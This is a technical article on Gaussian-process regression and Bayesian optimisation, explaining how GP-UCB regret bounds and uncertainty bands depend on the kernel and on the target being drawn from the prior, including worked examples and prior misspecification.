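# Why Gaussian-process uncertainty bounds depend on the kernel and on the assumption that the target is a draw from the prior

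## Gaussian-process regression, its uncertainty band and regret

Gaussian-process regression estimates an unknown function from a limited number of noisy measurements. At every input it gives a prediction and a standard deviation, which together form a band around the predicted curve that should contain the true function. Spatial statisticians call the method kriging. It is also the usual model in Bayesian optimisation, which searches for the maximum of a function that takes substantial time or resources to evaluate and uses the band to choose each new input.

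An algorithm tries to find high values of an unknown function $f$, defined on a set $D$ of possible inputs, in few rounds. In round $t$ it picks an input $x_t$ and receives $y_t = f(x_t) + \eta_t$, where $\eta_t$ is noise. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009) proved the first performance guarantees for this problem in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*. Their running example is a network of 46 temperature sensors in a building. Each reading drains a battery, so the algorithm must find the hottest spot from a few readings. A reading at one sensor gives information about the other 45 only under some assumption about $f$, because an unrestricted function can take any value right next to a measured point.

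### The prior and its kernel

The assumption is that the target function $f$ is drawn from a Gaussian process (GP) prior, a probability distribution over functions under which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. The prior is specified by a mean function, usually zero, and a kernel $k(x,x')$, which gives the prior covariance between $f(x)$ and $f(x')$. A function drawn from the prior is called a sample path. Not every function of two inputs is a valid kernel, because some would give a weighted sum of function values a negative variance.

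Two families dominate in practice. The squared-exponential kernel is

$$k(x,x') = \sigma_f^2 \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x-x'\|^2}{2\ell^2}\right).$$

The amplitude $\sigma_f$ sets the prior variance $\sigma_f^2$ of each function value. The lengthscale $\ell$ sets how quickly the correlation between two function values falls with the distance between their inputs. The correlation is 0.61 at one lengthscale, 0.14 at two and 0.01 at three. Sample paths of this kernel have derivatives of every order, which is a very strong smoothness assumption.

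The Matérn kernel has an extra parameter $\nu$ for smoothness. With $r = \|x-x'\|$ and $B_\nu$ a modified Bessel function,

$$k(x,x') = \sigma_f^2\,\frac{2^{1-\nu}}{\Gamma(\nu)}\left(\frac{\sqrt{2\nu}\,r}{\ell}\right)^{\!\nu} B_\nu\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{2\nu}\,r}{\ell}\right).$$

The Matérn kernel has a simple form for some values of $\nu$. For $\nu = 1/2$ it is $\sigma_f^2 e^{-r/\ell}$, whose sample paths are continuous but not differentiable. For $\nu = 5/2$, a common default, it is $\sigma_f^2\left(1 + \sqrt5\, r/\ell + 5r^2/(3\ell^2)\right)e^{-\sqrt5\, r/\ell}$. The sample paths become smoother as $\nu$ grows, and the kernel approaches the squared-exponential kernel as $\nu \to \infty$.

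### From prior to band

Suppose the noise terms are independent and Gaussian with variance $\sigma_\eta^2$. Conditioning the prior on $t$ observations gives another Gaussian process, the posterior, with mean and variance

$$\mu_t(x) = \mathbf{k}_t(x)^\top (K_t + \sigma_\eta^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{y}_t, \qquad \sigma_t^2(x) = k(x,x) - \mathbf{k}_t(x)^\top (K_t + \sigma_\eta^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}_t(x).$$

Here $\mathbf{y}_t$ lists the observed values, $K_t$ holds the kernel values between all pairs of observed inputs, and $\mathbf{k}_t(x)$ holds the kernel values between those inputs and $x$. The mean is a weighted sum of the observations. The variance is the prior variance minus the part that nearby data explain. The band is $\mu_t(x) \pm \beta_t\sigma_t(x)$ for some multiplier $\beta_t$, and $\beta_t = 1.96$ gives a 95 per cent interval at a single input.

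With one observation the matrices are just numbers, and the effect of the lengthscale is easy to compute by hand. Take the squared-exponential kernel with amplitude 1 and noise of standard deviation 0.1. A single reading at $x=0$ returns $y_1$, and the question is what the band looks like at $x=1$. The formulas reduce to

$$\mu_1(1) = \frac{k(0,1)}{1.01}\,y_1, \qquad \sigma_1^2(1) = 1 - \frac{k(0,1)^2}{1.01}.$$

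| Lengthscale | $k(0,1)$ | $\sigma_1(1)$ | 95% band if $y_1=1$ | 95% band if $y_1=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.607 | 0.797 | −0.96 to 2.16 | 1.44 to 4.57 |
| 3 | 0.946 | 0.338 | 0.27 to 1.60 | 4.02 to 5.34 |

In the column for $y_1 = 1$, tripling the lengthscale cuts the width of the band by more than half. A true value of zero at $x=1$ would lie well inside the wider band but outside the narrower one. The observation $y_1$ has the same distribution under both priors, Gaussian with variance 1.01, so it gives no evidence about which lengthscale is right. The difference in width comes entirely from the assumed lengthscale.

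More data provide evidence about the lengthscale, though a wrong value can still produce a plausible-looking fit. The *Regression* chapter of Rasmussen and Williams's *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (2006) shows this with points generated from a GP with lengthscale 1 and noise 0.1. It then fixes the lengthscale at 0.3 or 3 and tunes the amplitude and noise to maximise the marginal likelihood, the probability of the data under the model. At 0.3 the estimated noise drops to 0.00005, the curve bends sharply to pass through every point, and the error bars grow quickly in the gaps. At 3 the estimated noise rises to 0.89, so real variation in the function is treated as measurement error. The marginal likelihood is clearly higher for the correct settings in this example.

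### Surprising data do not widen the band

Between the last two columns of the table, the centre of the band jumps but its width stays the same in every digit, even though a reading of 5 would make anyone suspect that the amplitude was wrong. Such a reading lies about five prior standard deviations from zero, which has a probability below one in a million under the assumed prior.

**For a fixed kernel, the posterior variance depends on where the data were taken and not on the values observed**, which affect only the posterior mean. The formula for $\sigma_t^2(x)$ contains the observed inputs, the kernel and the noise variance, but not $\mathbf{y}_t$. The *Gaussian Processes* chapter of Roman Garnett's *Bayesian Optimization* (2023) derives that after one observation, the posterior standard deviation is the prior standard deviation times $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between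 the reading and the unknown value.

Other models behave differently, which shows that this is a modelling choice and not a law of inference. Shah, Wilson and Ghahramani (2014), in *Student-t Processes as Alternatives to Gaussian Processes*, call the Gaussian behaviour "somewhat disappointing" and study a process with heavier tails. Its posterior variance is the Gaussian one multiplied by

$$\frac{\kappa + S - 2}{\kappa + n - 2}, \qquad S = \mathbf{y}^\top (K + \sigma_\eta^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{y},$$

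where $n$ is the number of observations, $\kappa$ controls the heaviness of the tails, and $S$ measures how large the data are by the prior's own standard. If the prior is right, $S$ averages $n$ and the factor is close to one. With $\kappa = 5$, the reading of 1 in the example leaves the variance almost untouched (a factor of 0.998), while the reading of 5 multiplies it by 6.9 and so makes the standard deviation 2.6 times as large. That is a correction of overall scale only. One factor applies at every input, so it can't repair a wrong lengthscale.

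Most practitioners re-estimate the kernel's parameters as data arrive, so the observed values affect the width of the uncertainty band through those estimates. Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025) recommend this in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*. They argue that with a fixed kernel the band has the same width whatever the true function is, so its stated probability will not be correct unless the function is a sample from the specified prior. The band can still be too wide rather than too narrow, which is a much smaller problem for an optimiser than a band that misses the function.

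### What the 95 per cent refers to

A statement such as "the band contains the function with probability 95 per cent" can mean two quite different things.

Given the observed data, a **credible band** contains the function with a stated probability under the posterior. If someone repeated the whole experiment on the same function with fresh noise, a **confidence band** would contain that function in at least the stated share of repetitions. **Coverage** is the share actually achieved. The posterior formulas give a credible band, which is not guaranteed to be a confidence band.

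In the one-observation example, with the lengthscale still 3 and the multiplier still 1.96, the coverage of the 95 per cent band at $x=1$ depends strongly on the function. For a fixed function with $f(0)=1$ and $f(1)=1$, the band contains the truth in practically every repetition of the noise. For one with $f(0)=1$ and $f(1)=0$, it contains the truth in about 0.2 per cent of repetitions. Neither function has 95 per cent coverage. That figure is an average over functions weighted by the prior, which makes the second function rare. If such functions are more common in the world than under the prior, the average is taken over the wrong population.

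The coverage of a credible interval need not approach its nominal level as data accumulate. *Frequentist coverage and sup-norm convergence rate in Gaussian process regression* (2017) gives an example in which the prior is rougher than the true function and the coverage of a 95 per cent credible interval settles at 97.6 per cent. *Asymptotic frequentist coverage properties of Bayesian credible sets for sieve priors* (2016) reports other cases in which the coverage of credible sets from ordinary Gaussian priors tends to zero.

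There is a separate question of how many inputs and rounds the probability must cover at once. An interval with multiplier 1.96 is a statement about one input at one time. Take 100 inputs so far apart that their function values are independent under the prior. The chance that all 100 values lie inside their 95 per cent intervals is $0.95^{100}$, or 0.6 per cent, and pushing it back up to 95 per cent takes a multiplier of about 3.5. An optimiser needs this stronger kind of band, because it searches the whole set for the highest upper edge and may stop whenever the results look good. Neiswanger and Ramdas (2020), in *Uncertainty quantification using martingales for misspecified Gaussian processes*, state the requirement for a fixed function $f$ and a sequence of sets $C_t$ as

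$$\Pr(f \in C_t \text{ for all } t) \ge 1-\alpha,$$

which holds exactly when the error probability stays below $\alpha$ at every stopping time, including one that depends on the data.

### GP-UCB, regret and information gain

The algorithm that most of the theory concerns is GP-UCB, short for Gaussian-process upper confidence bound. In each round it evaluates the point where the upper edge of the band is highest:

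$$x_t = \arg\max_{x\in D}\; \mu_{t-1}(x) + \beta_t\,\sigma_{t-1}(x).$$

Srinivas and colleagues write $\sqrt{\beta_t}$ for the multiplier written here as $\beta_t$. GP-UCB can choose an input because its predicted value is high or because little is known about it, so a single rule handles both exploitation and exploration. In the example with $y_1 = 1$ and a multiplier of 1.96, the upper edge of the band is 1.19 at the measured point, rises to a peak of 2.20 at a distance of 1.26 lengthscales, and falls towards 1.96 far away. The kernel therefore affects where the search goes next as well as the width of the band. GP-UCB would take its next reading 1.26 units away if the assumed lengthscale is 1 and 3.77 units away if it is 3.

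Regret measures how well the search goes. If $x^*$ is a maximiser of $f$, the regret of round $t$ is $f(x^*) - f(x_t)$, and the cumulative regret is

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(f(x^*) - f(x_t)\bigr).$$

The algorithm never observes this number, since it does not know $f(x^*)$. Under a good algorithm, the average shortfall $R_T/T$ tends to 0. The best point so far is at least as good as the average one, so a bound on $R_T/T$ also bounds how far the value at the best point is below the maximum.

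How fast regret can shrink depends on how much there is to learn, and the theory measures this by information gain. For a set $A$ of inputs, the information gain is the mutual information between the function and the noisy observations at $A$, that is, the reduction in uncertainty about $f$ that those observations bring. For a Gaussian process it has a closed form, and the maximum information gain is its largest value over all sets of $T$ inputs:

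$$I(\mathbf{y}_A; f) = \tfrac12 \log\det\!\left(I + \sigma_\eta^{-2}K_A\right), \qquad \gamma_T = \max_{A\subset D,\;|A|=T} I(\mathbf{y}_A; f).$$

One reading in the running example is worth $\tfrac12\log 101 \approx 2.31$ nats (units of information in natural logarithms). A second reading at $x=1$ adds 2.08 nats if the lengthscale is 1 but only 1.26 if it is 3, because the first reading already determines more of the answer. The increments come straight from the posterior variance. Srinivas and colleagues show that

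$$I(\mathbf{y}_T; f) = \tfrac12\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\!\left(1 + \sigma_\eta^{-2}\sigma_{t-1}^2(x_t)\right),$$

and this identity lets them convert a sum of band widths into a bound on regret. A kernel that permits rougher functions has a larger $\gamma_T$, since each reading says less about its surroundings and more remains to be learned.

Like the variance, information gain does not depend on the observed values once the inputs are known, as *Correcting Boundary Bias and Observation Independence in Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) also notes. $\gamma_T$ can therefore be computed before the first evaluation. It measures how rich the assumed kernel is, regardless of the true function.

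The regret argument depends on the band containing $f$. When it does, the regret of a round is at most the full width of the band at the chosen point, and the widths shrink as readings accumulate. When it does not, the true maximum may lie above the upper edge in a region that GP-UCB does not sample, and while the kernel stays fixed, surprising values elsewhere will not widen the band there. Showing that $\mu_{t-1}(x) \pm \beta_t\sigma_{t-1}(x)$ contains $f$ at every input and in every round requires an assumption about $f$. Srinivas and colleagues proved regret bounds under two such assumptions, neither of which implies the other. The first is that $f$ is a sample path of the prior that the algorithm uses. The second is that $f$ is a fixed function with a bounded norm in the reproducing kernel Hilbert space, a space of functions built from the same kernel.

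## The regret theorem for an objective drawn from the prior

When $f$ is a sample path of the prior, Srinivas and colleagues bound the regret of GP-UCB in two theorems. Theorem 1 is for a finite set $D$ of $|D|$ inputs. The user picks a failure probability $\delta$ and runs GP-UCB with the multiplier

$$\beta_t = \sqrt{2\log\frac{|D|\,\pi^2 t^2}{6\delta}}.$$

Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

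$$R_T \le \beta_T\sqrt{C_1\,T\,\gamma_T}\quad\text{for every } T\ge 1, \qquad C_1 = \frac{8}{\log(1+\sigma_\eta^{-2})}.$$

The multiplier grows only like $\sqrt{\log T}$, and for the common kernels $\gamma_T$ grows much more slowly than $T$. The average shortfall $R_T/T$ therefore tends to zero. The premises are:

- The objective $f$ is a draw from a GP prior with mean zero and kernel $k$, where $k(x,x)\le 1$.
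- The algorithm computes its posterior with this same kernel, including the right lengthscale and amplitude.
- The noise terms are independent and Gaussian with the same variance $\sigma_\eta^2$ in every round.
- The algorithm knows $\sigma_\eta^2$.

The theorem also assumes that the algorithm uses the true noise level. After many readings at one input, the posterior standard deviation there is roughly the assumed noise level divided by the square root of the number of readings, while the actual error of the posterior mean scales with the true noise level. If the algorithm assumes a third of the true noise level, a multiplier of 4.4 gives about the same coverage at that input as a multiplier of 1.5 would with the correct noise level.

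### The proof, step by step

Fix a round $t$ and an input $x$. Given the readings so far, $f(x)$ is Gaussian with mean $\mu_{t-1}(x)$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{t-1}(x)$, because $f$ is a draw from the prior that the algorithm conditions on. The algorithm chose its earlier inputs by looking at earlier readings, which would spoil many classical confidence intervals. It does no harm here, since those choices depend on $f$ only through data that the posterior already takes into account. The Gaussian tail then gives

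$$\Pr\bigl(|f(x)-\mu_{t-1}(x)| > \beta\,\sigma_{t-1}(x)\bigr) \le e^{-\beta^2/2}.$$

This covers one input in one round, but the algorithm needs it to hold for all inputs in all rounds. The union bound (the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities) extends it to all of them. Srinivas and colleagues give round $t$ a share $6/(\pi^2t^2)$ of $\delta$ and split it equally among the $|D|$ inputs. The shares sum to one over all rounds, and solving for $\beta$ gives the multiplier in the theorem. With 1,000 inputs and $\delta=0.1$, the multiplier is 4.41 in round 1 and 6.15 in round 100.

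Now suppose the band contains $f$ everywhere. GP-UCB picked $x_t$ because its upper edge was the highest, so that edge is at least as high as the upper edge at the maximiser $x^*$, which in turn is at least $f(x^*)$. And $f(x_t)$ is no lower than the lower edge at $x_t$. The regret of the round is therefore at most the distance between the two edges at $x_t$:

$$f(x^*) - f(x_t) \le 2\beta_t\,\sigma_{t-1}(x_t).$$

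It remains to add up the widths. Square the inequality, and use the fact that $\sigma_{t-1}^2(x_t)\le 1$ to replace each variance by a constant times $\log(1+\sigma_\eta^{-2}\sigma_{t-1}^2(x_t))$. By the identity in the previous section, the sum of those logarithms is twice the information gain of the chosen inputs, which is at most $2\gamma_T$. Hence

$$\sum_{t=1}^T \bigl(f(x^*)-f(x_t)\bigr)^2 \le C_1\,\beta_T^2\,\gamma_T,$$

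and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $R_T^2\le T\sum_t (f(x^*)-f(x_t))^2$, finishes the proof.

Only the Gaussian tail bound uses the assumption that $f$ is a draw from the prior. The comparison of upper edges works for any function inside the band, and the identity for the information gain is algebra about the kernel matrix that holds whatever $f$ is. So a proof that the band contains $f$ under some other assumption, with some other multiplier, gives a regret bound of the same form. Theorem 3 of the same paper does this for a fixed function of bounded norm. If the kernel is wrong, the right-hand side of the bound can still be computed and still looks reassuring, but it is no longer guaranteed to bound the regret.

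### How loose the bound is

With amplitude 1, noise of standard deviation 0.1, 1,000 inputs, $\delta=0.1$ and $T=1{,}000$, we get $C_1=1.73$ and $\beta_T=6.86$. If every input has prior variance 1, any $T$ readings provide at least $\tfrac12\log(1+T/\sigma_\eta^2)=5.76$ nats of information, so the bound on $R_T$ is at least 685. This allows an average shortfall of 0.69 prior standard deviations per round. The true $\gamma_T$ is larger than 5.76 nats, which makes the bound looser still.

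The multiplier is also larger than necessary. Srinivas and colleagues drew functions from a squared-exponential prior with lengthscale 0.2 on 1,000 evenly spaced points in the unit interval. They ran each algorithm for 1,000 rounds and averaged the results over 30 draws. All the theorem's assumptions held, and the search rule with the recommended multiplier was competitive with the others, but dividing the multiplier's square by 5 did better in cross-validation. With that change, the multiplier starts at 1.97 instead of 4.41 and reaches 2.75 in round 100.

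Part of the slack comes from the union bound, which adds up 1,000 separate chances of failure although neighbouring points on this grid have almost identical values. But the theorem does not cover the reduced multiplier, which the best-performing version of GP-UCB in the paper used. At 1.97, the union bound on the probability of failure in the first round is about 143, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1.

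The same paper also tested GP-UCB on data from temperature and traffic sensors, using two-thirds of the data to estimate the kernel and optimising over readings from the rest. GP-UCB again did at least as well as the other methods tested. Because the objective was a set of real readings and the kernel was an estimate, these results are evidence about the algorithm, not the theorem.

### What "with high probability" averages over

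The probability $1-\delta$ refers to a two-stage experiment in which nature first draws $f$ from the prior and then draws the noise. Contal and Vayatis (2016), in *Stochastic Process Bandits*, say so explicitly for their own version of the theorem. Write $p(f)$ for the probability, over the noise alone, that the band misses a particular function $f$ somewhere. Theorem 1 rests on a bound for the average of $p(f)$ over the prior:

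$$\mathbb{E}_{f}\,[\,p(f)\,] \le \delta.$$

With $\delta = 0.1$, the band can fail every time on a tenth of the draws and never on the others. By Markov's inequality, the failure probability $p(f)$ can be 0.5 or more for at most a fifth of the draws, but there is no guarantee for any individual function.

Even with the theorem's larger multiplier, the band still misses the true value in the previous section's one-observation example, where the lengthscale was 3. With the two inputs 0 and 1 and $\delta=0.1$, the multiplier in round 2 is 3.12. For the fixed function with $f(0)=2$ and $f(1)=0$, a first reading at $x=0$ gives a band at $x=1$ from about 0.8 to 2.9, which excludes zero in practically every repetition. Given $f(0)=2$, a value of zero at $x=1$ is almost six standard deviations from the prior's conditional mean, so such functions have very little weight in the theorem's average over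 draws from the prior.

The average also does not constrain $p(f)$ on a set of functions with prior probability zero, since $p(f)$ could be 1 on the whole set without changing the average. For the squared-exponential and Matérn kernels, the reproducing kernel Hilbert space is one such set, so Theorem 1 does not imply a result for functions of bounded norm.

*On Regret Bounds of Thompson Sampling for Bayesian Optimization* (Takeno and Iwazaki, 2026) constructs an example in which a rare draw from the prior misleads Thompson sampling for many rounds. In each round, this algorithm draws a function from the posterior and evaluates the point where that function is highest. The example has two inputs with correlation one half. If the worse input has an extremely high value, the posterior estimate for the other is only about half as high, and the algorithm can stay with the worse input for half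 of all rounds. This happens with probability at least $c_1/T^{17}$ for some constant $c_1$. That probability is too small to matter in practice, but it rules out a regret bound for Thompson sampling that depends on $\delta$ only through $\log(1/\delta)$. GP-UCB has such a bound because its multiplier grows when the user asks for a smaller $\delta$. Takeno and Iwazaki conjecture that every algorithm without a similar setting to force exploration has the same limitation as Thompson sampling.

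### From a finite set to a continuum

On an interval or a cube the union bound breaks down, since it would have to cover infinitely many inputs. Theorem 2 handles a compact convex set $D\subset[0,r]^d$ by adding a premise about how steep the draws can be. For some constants $a,b>0$ and every coordinate $j$,

$$\Pr\Bigl(\sup_{x\in D}\Bigl|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\Bigr| > L\Bigr)\le a\,e^{-(L/b)^2}\quad\text{for all } L>0.$$

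With the multiplier

$$\beta_t=\sqrt{2\log\frac{2\pi^2t^2}{3\delta}+2d\log\Bigl(t^2dbr\sqrt{\log(4da/\delta)}\Bigr)},$$

GP-UCB then satisfies $R_T\le\beta_T\sqrt{C_1T\gamma_T}+2$ for all $T$, again with probability at least $1-\delta$.

In each round, the proof needs the band at only two points, the chosen point $x_t$ and the unknown maximiser $x^*$. The data determine $x_t$, so the Gaussian tail bound suffices there. For $x^*$, the proof uses a grid over $D$ that gets finer each round and that the algorithm never uses. The derivative condition gives a bound on the slope of $f$ that holds everywhere with high probability, so the grid can be made fine enough that $f(x^*)$ and the value at the nearest grid point differ by at most $1/t^2$. A union bound covers the grid points. The errors $1/t^2$ sum to $\pi^2/6$, which is where the extra 2 comes from. The prior now enters the proof twice, through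 the Gaussian tail and through the slope bound.

In one dimension, replacing the finite grid with the continuous interval changes the multiplier only modestly. For the squared-exponential kernel with amplitude 1 and lengthscale 0.2 on the unit interval, a standard formula for how often a Gaussian process crosses a level shows that $a=3.76$ and $b=7.07$ suffice. With $\delta=0.1$, the multiplier is then 3.73 in round 1 and 7.12 in round 100, compared with 4.41 and 6.15 for the grid of 1,000 points. In $d$ dimensions, the number of grid points is exponential in $d$, and the multiplier grows like $\sqrt{d\log t}$.

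Stationary kernels (those that depend only on $x-x'$) satisfy the derivative condition if they are four times differentiable. The squared-exponential kernel and Matérn kernels with $\nu>2$, including the common default $\nu=5/2$, meet this requirement. The Matérn kernel with $\nu=1/2$, also called the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck kernel, violates the condition because its sample paths have no derivative to bound. With amplitude and lengthscale 1, the average slope of a path between two points a distance $h$ apart has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{2/h}$, which is 14 at $h=0.01$ and 141 at $h=0.0001$. This grows without bound as $h$ shrinks, so no grid is fine enough for an argument that relies on a maximum slope. Srinivas and colleagues conjectured that a result like Theorem 2 does not hold for this kernel.

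Later work casts doubt on that conjecture. Contal and Vayatis replace the single grid with a sequence of finer and finer ones, a technique called chaining. They link each point to the nearest point of the next coarser grid. The difference between the two function values is Gaussian, and its standard deviation follows directly from the kernel, so the function need not be differentiable. This standard deviation halves from one grid to the next, while the multiplier needed to cover all the links grows only like the square root of the number of grids so far. The sum of the errors is therefore finite. This gives a regret bound of order $\sqrt{T\gamma_T\log T}$ that covers the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process. However, their algorithm maximises the upper edge over a grid that it refines as it goes, so it is closely related to GP-UCB but not identical to it. They also knew no suitable bound on $\gamma_T$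 for this kernel, so they could not turn the result into a rate.

Wang, Tan and Scarlett (2020), in *Tight Regret Bounds for Noisy Optimization of a Brownian Motion*, do obtain a rate for a process just as rough. Brownian motion on the unit interval is nowhere differentiable, yet their algorithm has expected regret of order $\sqrt T\log T$, and they prove that no algorithm can do better than order $\sqrt{T/\log T}$. The algorithm keeps a list of intervals that might contain the maximum, halves them and samples their endpoints repeatedly. It relies on the path inside an interval being independent of the path outside, given the values at the two endpoints. Most kernels do not have this property. Roughness alone therefore does not rule out regret near $\sqrt T$, but the result does not guarantee that GP-UCB achieves it.

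Chaining has since been applied beyond optimisation. *Posterior Sampling Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes for Continuous Control* (Flynn, Watson and colleagues, 2026) uses it to bound the regret of an algorithm that learns to control a system whose dynamics are a GP draw. The bound requires only a bounded kernel that satisfies a mild continuity condition, which all Matérn kernels meet.

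### Rates, old and new

To get a rate from either theorem, we need to know how fast $\gamma_T$ grows. Srinivas and colleagues proved that $\gamma_T=O((\log T)^{d+1})$ for the squared-exponential kernel, so regret is of order $\sqrt T$ up to logarithmic factors in any fixed dimension. For Matérn kernels they proved $\gamma_T = O(T^{d(d+1)/(2\nu+d(d+1))}\log T)$. Later work lowered the exponent of $T$ to $d/(2\nu+d)$, which gives regret of order $T^{(\nu+d)/(2\nu+d)}$ up to logarithmic factors.

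Even this rate is not the best possible. *Tight Regret Bounds for Bayesian Optimization in One Dimension* (Scarlett, 2018) proved that for draws from the squared-exponential kernel or a Matérn kernel with $\nu>2$, the best achievable regret in one dimension lies between order $\sqrt T$ and order $\sqrt{T\log T}$, so the exponent of $T$ does not depend on the smoothness parameter. But Scarlett's algorithm requires advance knowledge of features of the particular draw, such as the gap between its highest and second-highest peaks and the curvature at the top, and Scarlett did not expect it to perform well in practice. For seven years it remained unclear whether GP-UCB had higher regret than this or whether its analysis was loose.

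Iwazaki (2025), in *Improved Regret Bounds for Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound in Bayesian Optimization*, noticed that the old proof is loose because it replaces the information gain of the inputs actually chosen with the maximum $\gamma_T$, which is reached by inputs spread over the whole domain. If all $T$ readings were at the maximiser $x^*$, the gain would be only $\tfrac12\log(1+T/\sigma_\eta^2)$. The gain of GP-UCB lies between these extremes and moves towards the lower one. Its regret is already known to grow more slowly than $T$, so most of its choices must have values near the objective's maximum. A typical draw has a single highest peak that is roughly quadratic at the top, so inputs with nearly maximal values are close to $x^*$. The readings therefore concentrate in a shrinking ball around $x^*$, where further readings add little information. In a one-dimensional run of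 200 rounds with $\nu=5/2$, Iwazaki found that after about 30 rounds the information gain grew much as if every reading were at one point.

With this argument Iwazaki proved that GP-UCB has regret of order $\sqrt{T}\log T$ for the squared-exponential kernel, and $\sqrt T$ up to logarithms for Matérn kernels with $\nu>2$ and $2\nu+d\le\nu^2$. With $\nu=5/2$, the second condition holds only in one dimension. Takeno and Iwazaki removed it in 2026 by applying the shrinking-ball argument at successively smaller levels of regret, so $\nu>2$ is now enough in any fixed dimension. They also extended the result to Thompson sampling. For $\nu=5/2$, the exponent of $T$ in the regret bound for GP-UCB has fallen as follows, leaving out logarithms.

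| Dimension $d$ | Original bound | With the sharper bound on $\gamma_T$ | Since 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.50 |

The constants in these rates may depend heavily on the dimension, and Iwazaki warns that the bound is not very informative if $d$ grows even slowly with $T$. The constants also depend on how sharp and how isolated the highest peak of the draw is. Nobody has worked out this dependence as a function of the failure probability, so there is no matching bound on the expected regret. There is also no lower bound that holds with high probability, so the optimality of $\sqrt T$ in this sense is still a conjecture. It is also unknown whether the condition $\nu>2$, which excludes the widely used $\nu=1/2$ and $\nu=3/2$, is necessary.

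The improvement also depends more on the prior than the original theorem did. The original proof used the prior to justify the band and, on a continuum, to control the slope, and the new proof also uses it to establish the shape of the peak. A fixed function can be so nearly flat that its total regret stays within the old bound wherever the algorithm samples, so the readings need not concentrate near the maximiser. For this reason Iwazaki does not expect the argument to improve the worst-case regret for functions of bounded norm.

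## When the objective is drawn from a different prior

Theorem 1 requires the algorithm to compute its band from the same distribution that generates the objective. Suppose instead that $f$ is drawn from a Gaussian process $Q$, while the algorithm computes its band from another Gaussian process $P$. The objective is still random, so "with high probability" keeps its two-stage meaning. But the theorem's guarantee averages over functions drawn from $P$, while the user needs a guarantee for functions drawn from $Q$.

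### A simple transfer

One guarantee carries over with almost no work. The total variation distance between two priors is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \sup_{E}\,|P(E)-Q(E)|.$$

As in the previous section, let $p(f)$ be the probability, over the noise alone, that the band misses the function $f$ somewhere. This number depends on the algorithm and on $f$, and how nature came to choose $f$ makes no difference to it. On a finite set of inputs, write $\pi_P$ and $\pi_Q$ for the densities of the two priors. Since $p(f)$ lies between 0 and 1,

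$$\mathbb{E}_Q[p(f)]-\mathbb{E}_P[p(f)] = \int p(f)\,\bigl(\pi_Q(f)-\pi_P(f)\bigr)\,df \;\le\; \int \max\{\pi_Q(f)-\pi_P(f),\,0\}\,df = \mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

A guarantee that fails with probability at most $\delta$ under $P$ therefore fails with probability at most $\delta+\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$ under $Q$. The same argument works for the regret bound or any other event, and for any algorithm.

The trouble is that the distance is usually large. Let the true amplitude be 1.1 and the assumed amplitude 1, with everything else correct. At $n$ distinct inputs the function values have covariance matrix $1.21K$ under $Q$ and $K$ under $P$. Multiplying the values by $K^{-1/2}$ turns them into $n$ independent Gaussians with variance 1.21 or 1, so the kernel drops out of the comparison. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are, is

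$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\frac n2\,(1.21-1-\log 1.21)\approx 0.0097\,n,$$

and Pinsker's inequality bounds the total variation distance by $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$.

| Inputs $n$ | Pinsker's bound | Actual distance | Coverage of a 95% interval at one input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 92.5% |
| 100 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 92.5% |
| 210 | 1.01 | 0.67 | 92.5% |
| 1,000 | 2.20 | 0.97 | 92.5% |

With 207 or more inputs, Pinsker's bound on the total variation distance is at least 1, which is uninformative because that distance never exceeds 1. The actual distance is smaller, but on the previous section's grid of 1,000 inputs it still raises the upper bound on the failure probability from 0.1 to 1.07, which is also uninformative.

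Yet almost nothing has gone wrong with the band. If the readings have no noise, or if the noise is also 10 per cent larger than assumed, the error amounts to a change of units. The posterior mean is exactly right and the true posterior standard deviation is 1.1 times the computed one, so the band is too narrow by the same factor at every input and in every round. A multiplier of 1.96 does the work of 1.78, which gives the 92.5 per cent in the table. Multiplying $\beta_t$ by 1.1 restores Theorem 1 in full. (Without that correction, the union bound on failure in round 1 rises from 0.06 to 0.33 on the 1,000-point grid, so a small error in width is not free either.)

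Closeness in total variation is therefore sufficient for a guarantee to still hold, but far from necessary. The distance is also symmetric, so it is just as large when the assumed amplitude is 10 per cent too high, which only makes the band wider than needed.

### Singular and equivalent priors

An interval contains infinitely many inputs, and the distance in the amplitude example reaches 1. If we transform the values at infinitely many inputs into independent Gaussians as before, the average of their squares converges to 1 under $P$ and to 1.21 under $Q$, by the law of large numbers. The event "the average converges to 1.21" therefore has probability 0 under $P$ and 1 under $Q$. Priors that some event separates in this way are mutually singular, and the transfer bound is vacuous for them.

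Two priors are equivalent if they agree on which events have probability zero. Two Gaussian processes are always either equivalent or singular, with nothing in between, a result known as the Feldman–Hájek theorem. The criterion is easiest to read when both priors have mean zero and their kernels have the same eigenfunctions, with eigenvalues $\lambda_j$ and $\tilde\lambda_j$. The eigenvalue $\lambda_j$ is the prior variance of the $j$-th component of the function. With all eigenvalues positive, the priors are equivalent exactly when

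$$\sum_{j}\left(\frac{\tilde\lambda_j}{\lambda_j}-1\right)^2<\infty.$$

For a wrong amplitude every term is $0.21^2$, so the sum is infinite however small the error.

Two distributions are equivalent when they assign probability zero to the same events. All the pairs in the table are equivalent, even the pair at distance 0.97. Theorem 1 has a failure probability $\delta>0$, so equivalence alone does not guarantee that this probability stays small under the other distribution.

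### What data from a bounded region can identify

Which errors in a Matérn kernel make the prior singular? Zhang (2004), in *Inconsistent Estimation and Asymptotically Equal Interpolations in Model-Based Geostatistics*, answered this for a known smoothness $\nu$ and a bounded region of dimension at most three. Two such priors are equivalent if and only if they have the same value of

$$\frac{\sigma_f^2}{\ell^{2\nu}}.$$

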